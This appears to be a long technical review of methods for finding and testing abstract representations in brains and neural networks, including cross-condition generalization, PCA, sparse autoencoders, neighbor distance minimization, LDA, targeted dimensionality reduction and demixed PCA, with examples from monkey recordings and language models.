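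With no interaction (k = 0), no linear probe can separate the exclusive-or of shape and colour. With a moderate interaction (k = 0.5), a probe that uses unit 3 gets the exclusive-or right 84% of the time, and the probe for shape still transfers between colours with 91% accuracy. A layer can therefore have a high shattering dimensionality and keep its main variables fairly abstract.

### Context, value and action in monkeys

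Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures to study a task in which two monkeys had to keep track of rules that changed without warning. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched, which reversed the correct response for every image and changed the reward for two of them. Four images in two contexts made eight conditions, and three of the 35 dichotomies corresponded to the context, the value (whether there was a reward) and the action.

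The monkeys did badly on the first image after a switch. But once they had experienced the new rules, they performed above chance even on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They behaved as if the conditions in each context belonged together.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, 629 in the hippocampus and the rest in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (414) and the anterior cingulate cortex (335). Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, linear probes could decode most of the 35 dichotomies of the previous trial, and the shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75. But few dichotomies were abstract. Context and value were abstract in all three areas, while action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but only decodable in the hippocampus.

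The clearest evidence that decoding and abstraction differ comes from two sets of recordings with similar decoding accuracy. Probes decoded context with about 90% accuracy from the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex afterwards. CCGP was about 0.8 in the anterior cingulate recordings but at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal ones. Judged by decoding accuracy alone, the two populations would have seemed to represent context equally well.

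The evidence that abstraction matters for behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, the CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and these drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, and these drops were not significant. But they were nearly as large as the CCGP drops in the two prefrontal areas, and those estimates were much less precise. The data therefore don't establish that abstraction falls more than decodability when the monkeys make mistakes.

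The researchers also had to combine neurons from different recording sessions, which discards most information about how neurons vary together. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) is a follow-up with recordings from human brain regions including the hippocampus, amygdala and cortex.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who study language models independently arrived at a similar idea. In some models of word meaning, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

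*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept as linearly represented if there is a single direction u such that changing only that concept always moves the representation by a positive multiple of u, though the multiple can vary. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two binary variables, this is the same as a parallelism score of exactly 1. Without the requirement that the multiple be positive, the definition would also allow a score of −1, where both movements lie on one line but point in opposite directions. The parallelism score is more useful for trained networks than the yes-or-no definition because they seldom reach 1, and the score measures how close they are.

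In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish three claims within one influential version of the hypothesis, which correspond closely to the distinctions above. The first, that a linear probe can measure a concept, is about linear decodability. The second, that all the differences between matched pairs lie in one shared subspace, is about abstraction. The third, that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept, is closer to a claim about use. A successful probe supports only the first claim, although researchers often cite the whole hypothesis to justify their methods. Lee and colleagues also point out that the main theoretical arguments for the hypothesis apply only to a language model's last layer, so they don't guarantee that it holds in earlier layers.

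The hypothesis also does not hold for every concept. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the direction of a one-day step depends on the starting day, even though the activations clearly identify each day.

### Abstract across which conditions?

CCGP and the parallelism score compare conditions, so they depend on which conditions the investigator included. Testing all 35 dichotomies, as Bernardi and colleagues did, prevents an investigator from choosing only the variables that turn out to be abstract, but it doesn't make up for conditions missing from the experiment. For example, shape in the three-unit layer could be abstract across red and blue but not across sizes, and an experiment that used only one size wouldn't show this.

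Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, show how much this distinction matters in practice. They studied the final outputs of 46 image networks and tested, for example, whether the change from two to three has the same direction for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of image, they matched every picture of two with a similar picture of three, measured how well the differences in output aligned, and compared this alignment with that of random pairs.

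Within one kind of image, the change from two to three had a detectable direction in every network. Between different kinds, the directions agreed more than expected by chance in only 47% of comparisons. The figure was 18% for the change from dry to wet and 82% for the change from ancient to modern. These percentages can include very weak agreement, because a cosine as small as 0.03 could count as better than chance. In one network trained to classify images, the cosines for counting were between 0.45 and 0.59 within a kind of image, but never above 0.05 between kinds. In SigLIP, which learns to match images with text, the cosines between kinds ranged from 0.17 to 0.54. Testing only handwritten digits would not have revealed this difference between the two networks.

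Since no experiment can include every condition, a claim of abstraction should specify the conditions it covers, such as "abstract across colours". The claim is more informative when the held-out conditions differ greatly from the training set. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, researchers trained a probe to identify the context from one pair of colours, blue and green, and tested it on another pair, pink and khaki. By the end of learning, the probe transferred between the two pairs. This transfer is stronger evidence that the neurons represented context than success on new blue and green trials would have been.

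### Variables that change together

A probe can pass a transfer test by detecting a variable that is correlated with the category. Suppose every animal photograph in a collection contains grass, by day and by night, and no other photograph does. A probe that detects grass will transfer perfectly from day to night, and the investigator will report an abstract representation of animals. Holding out the night photographs doesn't reveal the error, because animals and grass appear together in both sets.

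In a commentary on the preprint *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, with the same title, Walters (2020) asked how the researchers could be sure that the monkeys' neurons represented context and not time, since trials from the same context came in blocks. The contexts switched many times in each experiment, so a slow drift in activity is an unlikely explanation. But anything else that changed at every switch would transfer to the held-out images just as context does. Bernardi and colleagues describe context as a variable that exists only in the order of the trials, so it may not be possible to separate it completely from a memory of recent events.

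With an artificial network, the solution is usually to break the correlation by including images of animals without grass and grass without animals. If that isn't possible, the investigator can at least test whether the correlated variable explains the result equally well. Calculating the same scores for the raw input also helps. Some variables, such as overall brightness, already have nearly parallel coding directions in the pixels, so a high score in the first few layers wouldn't show that the network had learned anything. This check matters more for layers closer to the input, and Yang and colleagues' theory of how abstraction changes with depth includes the abstraction of the input for the same reason.

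### What a low score means

A CCGP at chance shows that a linear probe trained in some conditions fails in others, but the layer may still encode the category. At k = 1, the three-unit layer has a parallelism score of 0, yet a probe trained on all four conditions identifies shape 98% of the time. A CCGP well below chance is even clearer evidence that the layer encodes the category, because reversing the probe's answers would make it accurate.

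Interpreting a low score also requires the ordinary decoding accuracy. If a probe trained on all conditions also fails, the layer may lack the category, represent it nonlinearly, or be too noisy for the number of examples. If that probe succeeds, the category is present but its direction or threshold changes between conditions.

Measuring a layer after its activation function can also lower the parallelism score. Yang and colleagues prove, for very wide two-layer networks and two kinds of activation function, that applying the function can't increase a positive score and generally reduces it. They tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing one activation function just before the point of measurement. Scores rose for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy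 was only about one percentage point.

Sometimes the score is low because the investigator has chosen the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the model's fourth layer. The abstract variable was ownership. The model also carried information about colour, but the direction from white to black reversed with every move, because a black stone belongs to the player about to move on black's turns and to the opponent on white's turns.

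## Finding subspaces without labels

A linear probe can only find a variable that the investigator has thought of and labelled, such as ownership in the Othello example. Label-free methods use structure in the activations themselves, so they could reveal a variable that nobody had proposed, although the investigator then has to work out what each subspace represents. These methods need another criterion for selecting directions, and the oldest is to select those along which the activations vary most.

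### Principal component analysis

PCA finds these directions in four steps:

1. Subtract each unit's average activation, so that the centre of the cloud is at zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C. Its entry for units i and j is the average product of their centred activations, so the entries on the diagonal are the units' variances.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along its direction.
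4. Sort the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and keep the first k.

These eigenvectors are the principal components. Researchers usually choose k as the smallest number of components that explains a set share of the total variance. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80% as a common threshold for brain recordings. *DECODESHARE* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries thresholds from 90% to 99% on the activations of large language models.

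Components can outnumber variables. A single angle describes a point on a ring, but a flat ring takes up two dimensions and a warped one takes up more. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from mice in which the activity formed a ring that tracked the direction of the animal's head, but the ring was so twisted that this one variable spread over many dimensions.

In the two-unit layer, where unit 1 is 3s + c + noise and unit 2 is 3s + noise, the variances are 10.01 and 9.01 and the covariance is 9. The eigenvalues solve

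(10.01 − λ)(9.01 − λ) − 81 = 0,

which gives 18.52 and 0.50.

| Component | Weights on units 1 and 2 | Share of variance | Accuracy for the category c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.73, 0.69 | 97.4% | about 57% |
| Second | 0.69, −0.73 | 2.6% | almost 100% |

The first component is close to the sum of the two units, so it is mostly nuisance. The second is close to their difference, and classifying inputs by it gets only about four in a million wrong. A variance threshold of 80%, 90% or even 97% would keep only the first component and discard the category. It is common to rescale each unit to a variance of 1 beforehand, but that doesn't help here because the first component still has 97% of the variance.

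PCA works much better if the category is the main source of variation. If the nuisance were a tenth as strong, so that each unit contained 0.3s instead of 3s, the first component would account for 92% of the variance and classify c correctly 99.8% of the time. Whether the category is the main source of variation depends partly on which inputs the investigator chooses. For instance, if the photographs are taken in similar lighting, lighting is less likely to dominate the first components.

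### Simple features take up more variance

Trained networks can have the same problem as the two-unit layer. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in such a network the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

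A plot of the first two principal components shows two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. In networks that learned more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

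The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks usually learn simple features earlier, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and the intermediate steps spread the feature's variance over more directions. Features present in a tenth of the training inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

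The bias sometimes favours the more complex feature. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of single objects. In those with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So an investigator can't correct for the bias by assuming that the hidden variables are the complex ones.

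If a PCA plot shows separate clusters for animals and other things, the layer clearly separates them, but a plot without such clusters is only weak evidence that it doesn't. An investigator who has labels can check by training a probe on the first two components, then on the first four, and so on up to the whole layer. Low variance isn't a sign of importance, though. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so most of the small components there have no effect on its answers.

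Shao and colleagues found a way to use PCA without relying on variance alone. They pooled a language model's activations from many tasks, such as arithmetic and commonsense questions, and computed the principal components. They then selected the components that accounted for at least 0.1% of each task's retained variance. Removing these components while the model was generating its answers lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other directions with equal total energy. This suggests that how widely the model used a direction mattered, apart from the direction's variance. The method isn't entirely free of labels, because it requires knowing which task each activation came from.

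### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can't return more directions than a layer has units, but a layer may represent more features than that through superposition, in which the features' directions aren't at right angles to one another. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for these directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large, unknown collection. To learn the collection, the researchers train a second network with a single hidden layer, which can be several times as wide as the layer under study. This network is trained to reconstruct the activation vector from its own hidden activations, while a penalty keeps most of those activations at zero. Each of its hidden units corresponds to one direction in the original layer.

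The autoencoder's features are often too fine-grained for someone looking for a category. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives the example of one feature for "the previous word is John" and another for "the previous word is Mary". The variable "previous word" would be spread over a great many such features, and nothing in the autoencoder's output would group them.

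One remedy, described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), is to cluster features with similar directions, reconstruct the activations from one cluster at a time, and apply PCA to each reconstruction. In GPT-2, this recovered the circle of weekdays and similar circles for months and years.

Not every cluster of features corresponds to a variable. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that, at a coarse enough scale, features that tend to occur together also lie closer together than chance would predict. For example, features related to mathematics and code formed a "lobe". This lobe is more like a subject area than a variable, since many of its features can be active at once, whereas a variable such as the day of the week has only one value for any given date.

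Sparse autoencoders may share PCA's preference for large signals. Lampinen and colleagues note that training minimises squared reconstruction error, so leaving out a feature with little variance adds little to the error.

### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn developed neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which looks for whole groups of features directly. NDM assumes that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". Mutually exclusive features can share a small subspace, even if their directions overlap, because the network never has to represent two of them at once. Features that often occur together would interfere if they overlapped, so training should push them into subspaces at right angles to each other.

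The researchers first checked this reasoning in a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 units and then reconstructs them. They divided the features into two groups of 20 and activated at most one feature from each group at a time. After training, directions within a group overlapped, while directions from different groups were at right angles. The separation weakened when each group was inactive three-quarters of the time, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

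To find such subspaces in a layer, NDM learns a rotation R of the activation space. It splits the coordinates of the rotated vector Rx into blocks, and each block is one subspace. For every input and every subspace, it finds the other input whose activity in that subspace is closest. It then adjusts R to reduce

(1/N) × the sum, over all N inputs and all subspaces, of the distance to the nearest neighbour.

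Suppose a layer with three units represents three mutually exclusive features in the plane of units 1 and 2, and two more along the axis of unit 3. The inputs lie along three lines when projected onto the plane, so each input has a close neighbour. If the method grouped units 1 and 3 instead, the projected inputs would fill an area and their neighbours would be further away.

This objective would also work in the two-unit layer. The difference between the units is always close to +1 or −1, so the inputs form two tight clusters along that direction. Splitting the layer into the difference and the sum gives a total neighbour distance roughly a quarter lower than splitting it into the original units does. Variance can't reveal these clusters, because two tight clusters can have the same variance as a smooth spread.

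There is also an argument for NDM that doesn't depend on mutually exclusive features. Distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough measure of entropy, or unpredictability, written H. A set of subspaces has a total correlation of

H(subspace 1) + … + H(subspace S) − H(whole layer),

which is zero if the subspaces are statistically independent. Rotating the layer doesn't change its overall entropy, so making the individual subspaces more predictable also makes them more independent. A consequence is that NDM will tend to keep correlated variables together. Huang and Hahn didn't expect it to separate a city's country from its continent, for example, because the country determines the continent in most cases.

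NDM uses a separate procedure to determine the number and size of the subspaces. It starts with many small blocks of equal size. At intervals during training, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divides it by their combined number of dimensions. If the result exceeds a threshold, the two blocks can merge. Training continues until no pair exceeds the threshold or the steps run out. In the 12-unit network, this produced two six-dimensional subspaces that matched the two groups of features almost perfectly. For networks with 160 and 400 features, the match was close but imperfect, mainly because the rotation got stuck before reaching the best solution.

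### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

In a real language model, nobody knows the correct subspaces. Huang and Hahn therefore relied on earlier studies of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer version of GPT-2, which had traced how it completes two kinds of sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two digits above 32 make sense. The earlier work showed where the model holds the information it needs for these answers. The five tests covered:

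- the previous word, in the fifth layer
- whether the repeated name came first or second, in the seventh layer
- the same information at the end of the sentence, in the ninth layer
- the repeated name itself, in the ninth layer
- the last two digits of the starting year, in the tenth layer

For each test, the researchers changed the relevant information in the sentence. They then copied the activity of one subspace at a time from the run on the changed sentence into the run on the original and measured the effect on the output. If a variable has its own subspace, copying that subspace should have a large effect and copying any other should have almost none.

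They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for the entire effect. A very large subspace could produce a high score just by containing everything, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. They considered a value above 0.6 satisfactory. The table gives the average over the five tests and three versions of the score.

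| Source of the subspaces | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Original unit axes | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA, with the highest-variance components in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| PCA, with the highest-variance components in the largest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Clustered sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

The clearest result was for the previous word. Copying one 64-dimensional subspace changed the difference between the two names' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) by 3.60, while copying the next most important subspace changed it by 0.03. For the starting year, one subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points and the next by about 5. NDM did less well on the repeated name, scoring 0.50 before any adjustment for size or variance, compared with 0.74 for the clustered autoencoder features.

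The score of 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 24 combinations of settings using the same five tests. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. But they also chose the best of 13 settings for the autoencoder features, which scored 0.56, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings beat that. The advantage over PCA is more secure, since even the worst NDM setting scored higher than PCA. The scores of the two best NDM settings also fell from 0.71 to about 0.6 when the activations came from a text collection closer to GPT-2's own training data.

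### What the subspaces contain

To interpret the subspaces, Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million activations. For a chosen activation, they found others that pointed in nearly the same direction within one subspace and read the texts they came from. GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the token "a" in the phrase "under a different licence", the matches in one subspace were other occurrences of "a". In another subspace, the matching tokens came after "under". In other subspaces, the matches were at a similar position in the text, around the 118th token, or came from passages about licences and permissions.

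The researchers examined all 11 subspaces of the fifth layer:

| Apparent content | Dimensions of each subspace |
|---|---|
| The current token and its immediate context | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 |
| Whether the current token is a repetition | 64 |
| The previous token | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Topic | 32 |
| Unclear | 32, 32 |

What a subspace represented usually stayed the same from one text to another, as an abstraction requires. But the subspace for repetition represented the current token when there was no notable repetition, so its meaning depended on the input. The interpretations also depend on how the researchers read the examples. For some subspaces, the researchers had to accept less similar activations to find enough matches.

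A subspace can matter even if its content is obscure. In one of the unclear subspaces, almost all activations pointed in the same direction and differed only in size. A subspace in the ninth layer had the same pattern, and it had the largest effect in the test of whether the repeated name came first or second. Someone who kept only easily interpreted subspaces would have discarded it.

### Larger models and smaller categories

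Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", then asked them to complete the same sentence. A model could copy "Literature" from the text or answer "Physics" from what it had learned in training. The researchers disrupted the model's recall by replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name, and disrupted copying by replacing only the first.

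Qwen normally copied the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace of its 12th layer (of 28) with those from the version with two invented names raised this to 100%. Using activations from the version with one invented name instead had no effect on how often Qwen answered from stored knowledge. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only how often Qwen copied the answer from the text. Some of Gemma's subspaces were similarly specific, but in subspaces from PCA or random rotations, the effects on the two kinds of answer tended to rise and fall together.

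These results are harder to interpret than those for GPT-2 because nobody had traced how the two models complete such sentences. The researchers acknowledge that a subspace might carry the stored knowledge itself or only something that helps retrieve it, such as the fact that a name is repeated. They also tried several combinations of settings for NDM and kept the best.

NDM assumes that meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other, and it uses the same rotation for every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a language model's activations as many local regions, each with its own few directions. This more flexible description may fit the activations better, but a direction that applies only within one region isn't abstract across regions.

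The size of the subspaces is probably a bigger obstacle for someone looking for a category such as "animal". Huang and Hahn began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions. They think models very likely also use variables with only a few possible values, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, which would occupy much smaller subspaces. In a language model, the difference between animals and other things might be one direction within a 128-dimensional subspace for the current token. NDM could then narrow the search from 768 dimensions to 128, but finding the direction would still require examples labelled as animals or not.

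## Finding subspaces from task labels

With labels, researchers can look directly for a category's direction. The simplest method subtracts one category's average activation from another's, and the most elaborate splits a layer's activity into a separate part for each labelled variable. All of these methods give each unit a weight, so they can find only information that a linear readout could use. They differ mainly in how they handle everything else that affects the activations.

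### Difference of means

This method takes the average activation vector of the inputs in the category, m₊, and subtracts the average of the other inputs, m₋:

w = m₊ − m₋

The score of an input is w·x, and the usual threshold is halfway between the scores of the two category averages. This is the simple probe that reached 86% with 200 images in the imaginary 512-unit face layer. If the variation within each category is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction, no linear probe does better.

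In the two-unit layer, the category averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w is (2, 0). The method therefore uses only unit 1, and its accuracy stays at 63%. More data wouldn't help, because unit 2's true average is the same for both categories.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for the way units vary together. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋),

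where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. To compute it, the investigator subtracts each category's own average from its activation vectors and then takes the covariance of what remains. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot within a category and increases the weight on directions that vary little.

For the two-unit layer, Σ has 9.01 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere. Multiplying (2, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives about (100.06, −99.94), which points almost exactly along unit 1 minus unit 2. Accuracy rises from 63% to almost 100%.

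LDA did this without any labels for the nuisance, using only the fact that the two units rise and fall together within a category. That is a big advantage in a trained network, where nobody can list all the nuisance variables. But LDA requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 500,000 distinct entries for a 1,000-unit layer, compared with only 1,000 numbers for the difference of means.

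### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Many experiments have several labelled variables, and the investigator wants an axis for each. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, developed targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) for this purpose. As Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, the method works like this:

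1. Average the activity within each condition, run PCA on the averages and keep the leading components.
2. For each unit i, fit a regression on the task variables, such as xᵢ = βᵢ₀ + βᵢ₁·(stimulus) + βᵢ₂·(decision) + noise.
3. For each variable, collect the coefficients of all the units into one vector.
4. Project this vector onto the components kept in step 1, which removes some of the noise.
5. If the activity changes over time, repeat the regression at each moment and keep the vector from the moment when it is longest.
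6. Put the vectors in order, and remove from each one its overlap with those before it, so that the final axes are at right angles.

If a two-valued category is the only variable in the regression, its coefficients are half the difference of means. TDR can therefore cancel a nuisance only if the investigator has labelled it. Even then, the result depends on which variable comes first in step 6. In the two-unit layer, the regression gives (1, 0) for the category and (3, 3) for the nuisance. If the category comes first, its axis stays at (1, 0) and accuracy at 63%. If the nuisance comes first, removing the overlap changes the category's axis to (0.5, −0.5), and accuracy rises to almost 100%.

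This problem also occurs in real data. When Kobak and colleagues applied TDR to four sets of brain recordings, they got the best results by choosing a different order for different tasks. TDR's first step is also risky because it uses PCA, which can discard a category with little variance.

### Choosing between motion and colour

Mante and colleagues used TDR to study how two monkeys ignored irrelevant information. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The strengths of the motion and the colour changed randomly from trial to trial.

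The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons, in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most recordings reflected several task variables at once. TDR reduced the recordings to 12 principal components and then to four axes, one each for choice, motion, colour and context (which judgement the cue called for).

In the first monkey, motion and colour each moved the population along their own axis by similar amounts whether or not they were relevant. This contradicts a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. When the monkey was judging colour, strong motion moved the population further along the motion axis than moderate motion did when the monkey was judging motion. Yet the strong motion barely affected the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had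 a large effect on it.

The axes for choice, motion and colour also pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts, although the context shifted the activity to a different region of the space. This is evidence against two other explanations, in which the brain rotates either the input direction or the choice direction to align them when the input is relevant. Abstraction across contexts also requires stable directions, though Mante and colleagues did not measure CCGP.

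The second monkey's recordings matched the first's for motion but not for colour. Its regression coefficients for colour were strongly correlated with those for choice, so removing the overlap left little on the colour axis. The researchers could therefore neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour in this monkey.

### A network trained on the same task

To look for a mechanism that would fit the recordings, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back to one another at each time step. Each unit received noisy motion and colour signals, plus two signals indicating the context. The network's answer was a weighted sum of its units' activity. They trained the network to give the right answers but put few constraints on how it reached them.

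The trained network ignored the irrelevant input when choosing, and its population activity had the main features of the monkeys' recordings. It used an approximate line attractor and a selection vector. The line attractor is a line of states at which the activity tends to stay, so the activity's position along it can store the evidence so far. An input pushes the activity off the line, and the activity then settles back at a position that depends on the overlap between the push and the selection vector. The selection vector changes with the context, so the same push from the motion signal can change the stored evidence in one context and have almost no lasting effect in the other.

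TDR's axes describe where the activity goes, while the selection vector describes how the network responds to a perturbation. Recorded activity alone may not be enough to determine that response. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that explained them equally well. In one, context changed the interactions within the population, and in the other, it subtly changed the inputs.

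### More than one direction for each variable

TDR gives each variable a single axis, but a variable's direction can change during a trial. Model-based TDR replaces the separate steps with one statistical model of single trials. In outline, it describes the population's activity at time t as

x(t) = b(t) + v₁W₁s₁(t) + … + v_P W_P s_P(t) + noise.

Here v_p is the value of variable p on that trial, b(t) is the activity common to all trials, the columns of W_p span the variable's subspace, and s_p(t) describes how the variable's effect moves within that subspace. The investigator fits all variables together and adds a dimension to a variable's subspace only if this improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

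Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that context, decisions and both kinds of sensory information each took up several dimensions. The activity first built up in a straight line and then rotated. A method limited to one axis per variable would miss much of the rotation. But a layer that produces one activation vector per input has no time courses for their model to fit, so each numerical variable again gets one direction. In a language model, position in the text can take the place of time.

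### Demixed principal component analysis

Demixed PCA (dPCA) combines PCA's aim of reconstructing the activity with the use of labels. Kobak and colleagues first split the activity into parts. For two variables, such as stimulus and decision, and with the overall average removed, the split is

X = X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise.

X contains one activation vector per column. X_stimulus replaces each vector with the average for its stimulus, and X_decision does the same for decisions. The interaction is what remains of each condition's average after subtracting these two parts, and the noise is the difference between each vector and its condition's average. Recordings over time also have a condition-independent part, which changes during a trial in the same way for every stimulus and decision.

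The three-unit layer from the earlier example, with activity (s, c, k·s·c), splits into a shape part (s, 0, 0), a colour part (0, c, 0) and an interaction part (0, 0, k·s·c).

For each part X_φ, dPCA then fits a decoder D, which reads a few numbers from the full activity, and an encoder F, which turns those numbers back into activity. They minimise

‖X_φ − F D X‖²,

the total squared error. The decoder receives the full activity but has to reproduce only one part of it, so any influence from another variable adds to the error. The solution takes three steps:

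1. Ignore the limit on dimensions and compute the best linear map from the activity to the part, A = X_φXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Run PCA on AX and keep the leading directions, U.
3. Set F = U and D = UᵀA.

Suppose that the nuisance in the two-unit layer takes a few labelled values, with the same variance as before. Then dPCA gives the following weights on units 1 and 2:

| Variable | Decoder (reads the variable) | Encoder (shows how it moves the units) |
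|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.98, −0.98 | 1, 0 |
| Nuisance | 0.01, 1.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The category's decoder subtracts the units, as LDA does, but its encoder correctly places the category in unit 1. An investigator who has both is less likely to assume that a probe's weights show where the information is, a mistake Haufe and colleagues warned about.

For a category with two values, measured once per input, dPCA and LDA give the same reading direction up to scale. With more values they can differ, because LDA is designed to maximize the separation between values, while dPCA is also designed to preserve the distances between them. If two stimuli produce similar activity and a third produces very different activity, LDA may space all three equally. The two methods gave very similar components in all four of Kobak and colleagues' datasets, perhaps because the decisions had two values and the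 stimuli were fairly evenly spaced.

### How well dPCA separates variables

In one of those datasets, monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. The dataset included 832 prefrontal neurons and 12 conditions, one for each combination of six frequencies and two decisions. For each neuron and component, Kobak and colleagues measured the share of variance that came from the largest part of the split. This share averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components. The dPCA components also explained almost as much total variance as the principal components, whereas TDR's two axes for stimulus and decision explained only 22%.

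Each component's weights formed a single cluster around zero across the whole population, and a clustering algorithm found no distinct groups of neurons in any dataset, so the separation did not come from specialised neurons. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) also conclude from a wider review that variables can have separate readouts even when individual neurons mix them in every proportion.

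A cleanly separated component isn't necessarily abstract. In the three-unit layer, dPCA finds a perfect shape component at any value of k, even when k is 2 and a probe trained on red shapes gets almost every blue shape wrong. The failure shows up in the interaction part, which has four times the variance of the shape part when k is 2. For this layer, that ratio is the ν in Yang and colleagues' formula, so it also determines the parallelism score. Reporting the shape component without the size of its interactions would hide this failure.

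### When right angles are a finding

PCA requires its components to be at right angles, so finding one variable on the first component and another on the second doesn't show whether the network keeps their directions apart. TDR also requires its final axes to be at right angles. dPCA fits each variable's encoders separately, so encoders for different variables can be at any angle, and only those for components of the same variable must be at right angles. In the two-unit layer, the encoders for the category and the nuisance are 45 degrees apart.

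In their 2014 preprint, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak and colleagues reported that essentially orthogonal readouts could extract all the task variables they had measured. They qualified this claim in the 2016 version, where 38 of 277 pairs of encoding axes for different variables (14%) were significantly non-orthogonal. Without the condition-independent axes, 8 of 53 pairs were.

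This is a real finding, since the method could have produced other angles, but it doesn't show that the brain or the training made the directions orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions among N units has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is about 0.035 for 832 neurons, so unrelated directions will be almost at right angles by chance. The test was sensitive enough to count a pair 83 degrees apart as non-orthogonal. At the researchers' threshold, chance would produce fewer than one such pair in 277, so the 38 exceptions are in some ways the more surprising result. In those pairs, neurons with a large weight for one component tended to have a large weight for the other.

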